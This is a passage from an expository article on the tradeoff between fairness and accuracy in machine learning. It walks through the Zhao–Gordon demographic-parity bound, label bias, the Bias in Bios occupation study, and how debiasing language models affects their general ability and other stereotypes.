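This is an extreme case of a result that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for yes-or-no predictions. If a program satisfies demographic parity, so that it answers "yes" at the same rate for both groups, then

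error rate for group 1 + error rate for group 2 ≥ |b₁ − b₂|.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the base rates, the share of each group for whom "yes" is the correct answer. In the nurse example, the question is whether the nurse is a woman, so the base rates are 100% and 0%.

For a less extreme case, suppose a program reads online profiles and predicts who is a software developer. In this pool, 30% of the men and 10% of the women are developers. Under demographic parity, the program must answer "yes" for the same share r of each group. The proof takes three steps:

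1. The program should answer "yes" for 30% of the men and actually does so for r. Only errors can make these shares differ, so its error rate for men is at least |0.30 − r|.
2. By the same argument, its error rate for women is at least |r − 0.10|.
3. The distance from 0.10 to r plus the distance from r to 0.30 can't be less than the direct distance from 0.10 to 0.30. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

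The developer can decide which group bears the errors but can't avoid them:

| Share of each group labelled as developers | Lowest possible error rate for men | Lowest possible error rate for women |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |

In the middle row, the program misses a third of the male developers, and half of the women it labels as developers are not developers. For every value of r, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

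The bound holds for every algorithm, no matter how much data it has. Relaxing demographic parity lowers the bound. If the program may answer "yes" for 5 percentage points more men than women, the error rates must add up to at least 15 points.

Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error rate can stay low while a minority's error rate is high. For example, if only 5% of the profiles belong to women and r is 30%, the program could be wrong about just 1% of people, but all of them would be women.

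The bound applies only to demographic parity. Equal opportunity, another common definition of fairness, requires a program to recognize the same share of the true cases in each group, for example the same percentage of female developers as of male developers. A program that makes no mistakes meets that condition even when the base rates differ.

### When the recorded answers are wrong

Zhao and Gordon assume that the recorded answers, or labels, are correct. Suppose instead that a program predicts who is qualified for a job, and its labels come from interviewers who passed 30% of the men and 10% of the women, although 20% of each group were qualified.

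A program that passes 20% of each group could be right about everyone, yet its error rates for men and women, measured against the interviewers' labels, would add up to at least 20 points. In that case, a program that scored 100% against the labels would be wrong about at least 10% of the men and 10% of the women. The apparent loss of accuracy from making the program fair would come entirely from errors in the labels.

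Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this argument with simulations, because real datasets rarely include both correct and biased labels. They used artificial data and COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. For COMPAS, they treated the recorded outcomes as correct, selected cases so that both groups had the same rate of reoffending, and then added biased labels. They trained several classifiers on the biased labels and measured their accuracy against both the biased and the correct labels.

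The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary classifier when Wick and colleagues measured accuracy against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the correct labels. This advantage grew as the researchers increased the bias. When they kept the original difference between the groups in COMPAS, fairness reduced accuracy even against the correct labels until the label bias was large enough, after which it improved accuracy.

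*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal without simulating labels, using a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The methods that seemed to best balance fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. A developer who picks a method by its score on biased labels may therefore pick the wrong one.

A biased choice of training examples causes a different problem. Wick and colleagues removed some of one group's positive examples from the training data while holding label bias fixed. Two of the three fair methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The third remained fair because it also compared the groups' average predictions on a large set of unlabelled examples, from which nothing had been removed. One of the two methods that failed was reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others. *How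 to be fair?* (2024) reports that reweighing corrects a biased selection but not biased labels. The results may differ because Wick and colleagues simulated both problems at once.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make a related argument but assume that the labels are correct. They attribute the problem to information, such as a test score, that distinguishes qualified from unqualified people less well in a disadvantaged group. They define fairness as equal opportunity, not demographic parity.

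In the example, qualified people score 4 on average in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Half of each group is qualified, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The most accurate cutoff is halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. These cutoffs reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group.

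Lowering the second cutoff to 2 makes both figures 2.3%. But the program then accepts 15.9% of the unqualified people in the disadvantaged group, and its error rate for that group rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. If unqualified people in this group had also averaged 0, a cutoff of 2 would have been both fair and the most accurate choice.

Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal scores always exist in theory, but this is a weak claim because it doesn't show that a better test would produce them. Their more useful result is that the conflict shrinks whenever a new measurement helps distinguish qualified from unqualified people beyond what the first score shows. With the second test in their example, the error rate under equal opportunity would fall from 9.1% to about 7.3%.

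These results are mathematically compatible. The main disagreement is over whether the data describe the groups correctly. Zhao and Gordon's bound represents a real loss of accuracy if the recorded difference in base rates is real, whereas Wick and colleagues assume that the true rates are equal, an assumption Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". The true difference could also be smaller than the recorded one without being zero. If the true rates were 22% and 18% instead of the recorded 30% and 10%, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 4 percentage points, not 20.

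A drop in accuracy is a real loss when measured against official statistics on who currently works as a nurse, but it may not be one when measured against past hiring decisions.

### Recognizing surgeons from their biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured the gender gap on a task close to recruiting, and how much accuracy was lost by reducing it. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and removed the first sentence of each, which named the occupation. Three kinds of classifier predicted the occupation from the rest. The simplest used only which words occurred, another averaged their word vectors, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order.

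For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the share of women and the share of men whom the classifiers recognized correctly. The more female an occupation was, the better the classifiers recognized women in it relative to men, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Among the surgeons it recognized, women's share was therefore

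(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 11.6%.

A recruiter who searched with this classifier would see an even larger share of men than the profession has. If the surgeons it recognized became the next pool of candidates and it screened them at the same rates, women's share would fall to about 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with the neural network, and the imbalances kept growing.

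Some of the gap came directly from gendered words. Removing first names and swapping words such as *she* and *he* changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the classifier. The simplest classifier had labelled some female surgeons as professors or physicians, but it labelled them as surgeons once their pronouns were male.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers on biographies without first names, gendered pronouns or titles such as *Mrs*. The gender gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that reducing a bias can leave accuracy almost unchanged when the rest of the text contains enough information about the person's work.

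Editing the biographies only partly fixed the problem. The correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation was still 0.71 to 0.74. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, a separate classifier correctly identified the subject's gender from the edited biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time. Words such as *husband* and *women* still indicated gender, and many other words correlated weakly with it. Women and men may also describe the same job differently or specialize in different parts of it.

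Removing more gender information has reduced accuracy more. On similar biographies, LEACE lowered the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier by 2 points, and iterative nullspace projection lowered it by almost 6.

### Effects on general ability

Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing barely changed the benchmark scores of word vectors. Shrestha and Srinivasan found only a small rise in perplexity after training Llama models toward official job shares. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how much accuracy language models lose depends more on the method than on the goal of reducing bias.

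*BiasGym* (2025) compared two ways of changing a model's internal computations. Steering the activations did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Switching off attention heads, the components that pass information between words, lowered scores by 3% on average.

Editing a model's weights seems riskier. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found that a weight-editing method called Task Vector reduced bias more than preference training did, but lowered the model's general abilities. BiasEdit, another such method, trains small networks to change a model's weights until stereotyped sentences and their opposites are equally probable. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that BiasEdit significantly reduced every tested model's language-modelling score, which is the percentage of examples in which a model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one.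 The paper's own method changed that score by only 0.2 to 1.42 points.

The most recent results are better still. *Acmite* (2026) reports that Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model averaged 73.10 before debiasing and 73.24 after, across three tests of science questions, school mathematics and everyday physical reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method preserved more ability than BiasEdit and two forms of preference training. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) also reports that its method largely preserved general ability.

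These figures show that a large loss is avoidable, but they probably make the methods look better than they are. Researchers who propose a method can tune it until the results they report look good, and they have less reason to tune the methods they compare it with. The tests cover reasoning and general knowledge, so they could also miss narrower damage, such as a model no longer correctly identifying which jobs are held mostly by women.

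### Effects on other biases

Changing how a model treats gender can also change how it treats race, religion or disability. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten open models with at most 7 billion parameters. They targeted StereoSet's four kinds of stereotype (gender, profession, race and religion) one at a time and measured the effect on all four.

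Their main score combines coherence and bias:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

LMS is the language-modelling score, and SS is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. A perfectly coherent and balanced model has a combined score of 100. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted stereotype in only 20.6% of cases, and it fell significantly for the other stereotypes in 31.5%.

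A lower ICAT doesn't necessarily mean more bias. Suppose a model has an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, which gives an ICAT of 72. If an edit brings SS to a perfect 50 but lowers LMS to 70, ICAT falls to 70 even though the model no longer favors the stereotype. Part of the 31.5% may therefore come from lost coherence. In one case where BiasEdit greatly reduced a stereotype it had not targeted, LMS fell by more than 20%.

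The methods also often failed to reduce the stereotype they targeted. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of runs, but the other three did so in only 35% to 45%. The results are therefore evidence of weak methods as much as evidence that reducing one bias causes harm elsewhere. The largest effects on untargeted stereotypes, good and bad, involved religion, for which the test had only 78 examples. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the quality of StereoSet's sentences.

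*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports a more specific side effect of preference training on gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. With no other information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the female teacher has less experience and bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man.

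Training on gender raised overall accuracy for every other attribute in all three models. But the average concealed a decline on questions about physical appearance that gave too little information:

| Model | Too little information, before | Too little information, after | Enough information, before | Enough information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
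| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

The models apparently became more willing to pick a person, which helps when the text supports an answer and hurts when it doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because on questions the text doesn't answer, Llama also got worse for sexual orientation and disability but improved from 68.5% to 80.1% for race. The scores don't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more bias.

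Some of the overall gains may have little to do with fairness. Before training, Mistral often failed to give its answer in the required format, and training on similar questions largely fixed this. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the test. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

Debiasing can also have beneficial side effects. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiased three small BERT-type models for gender and race only, but their scores also improved for nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, BERT's overall score fell from 60.48 to 51.86. TinyBERT's fell from 58.16 to 46.22, which is closer to 50 but on the opposite side of it.

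These studies of side effects all used prepared sentences or multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether a model that writes about more female lawyers will also change the race or age of its characters. Shen and colleagues found such an effect in images, where balancing gender and race reduced the share of older people.
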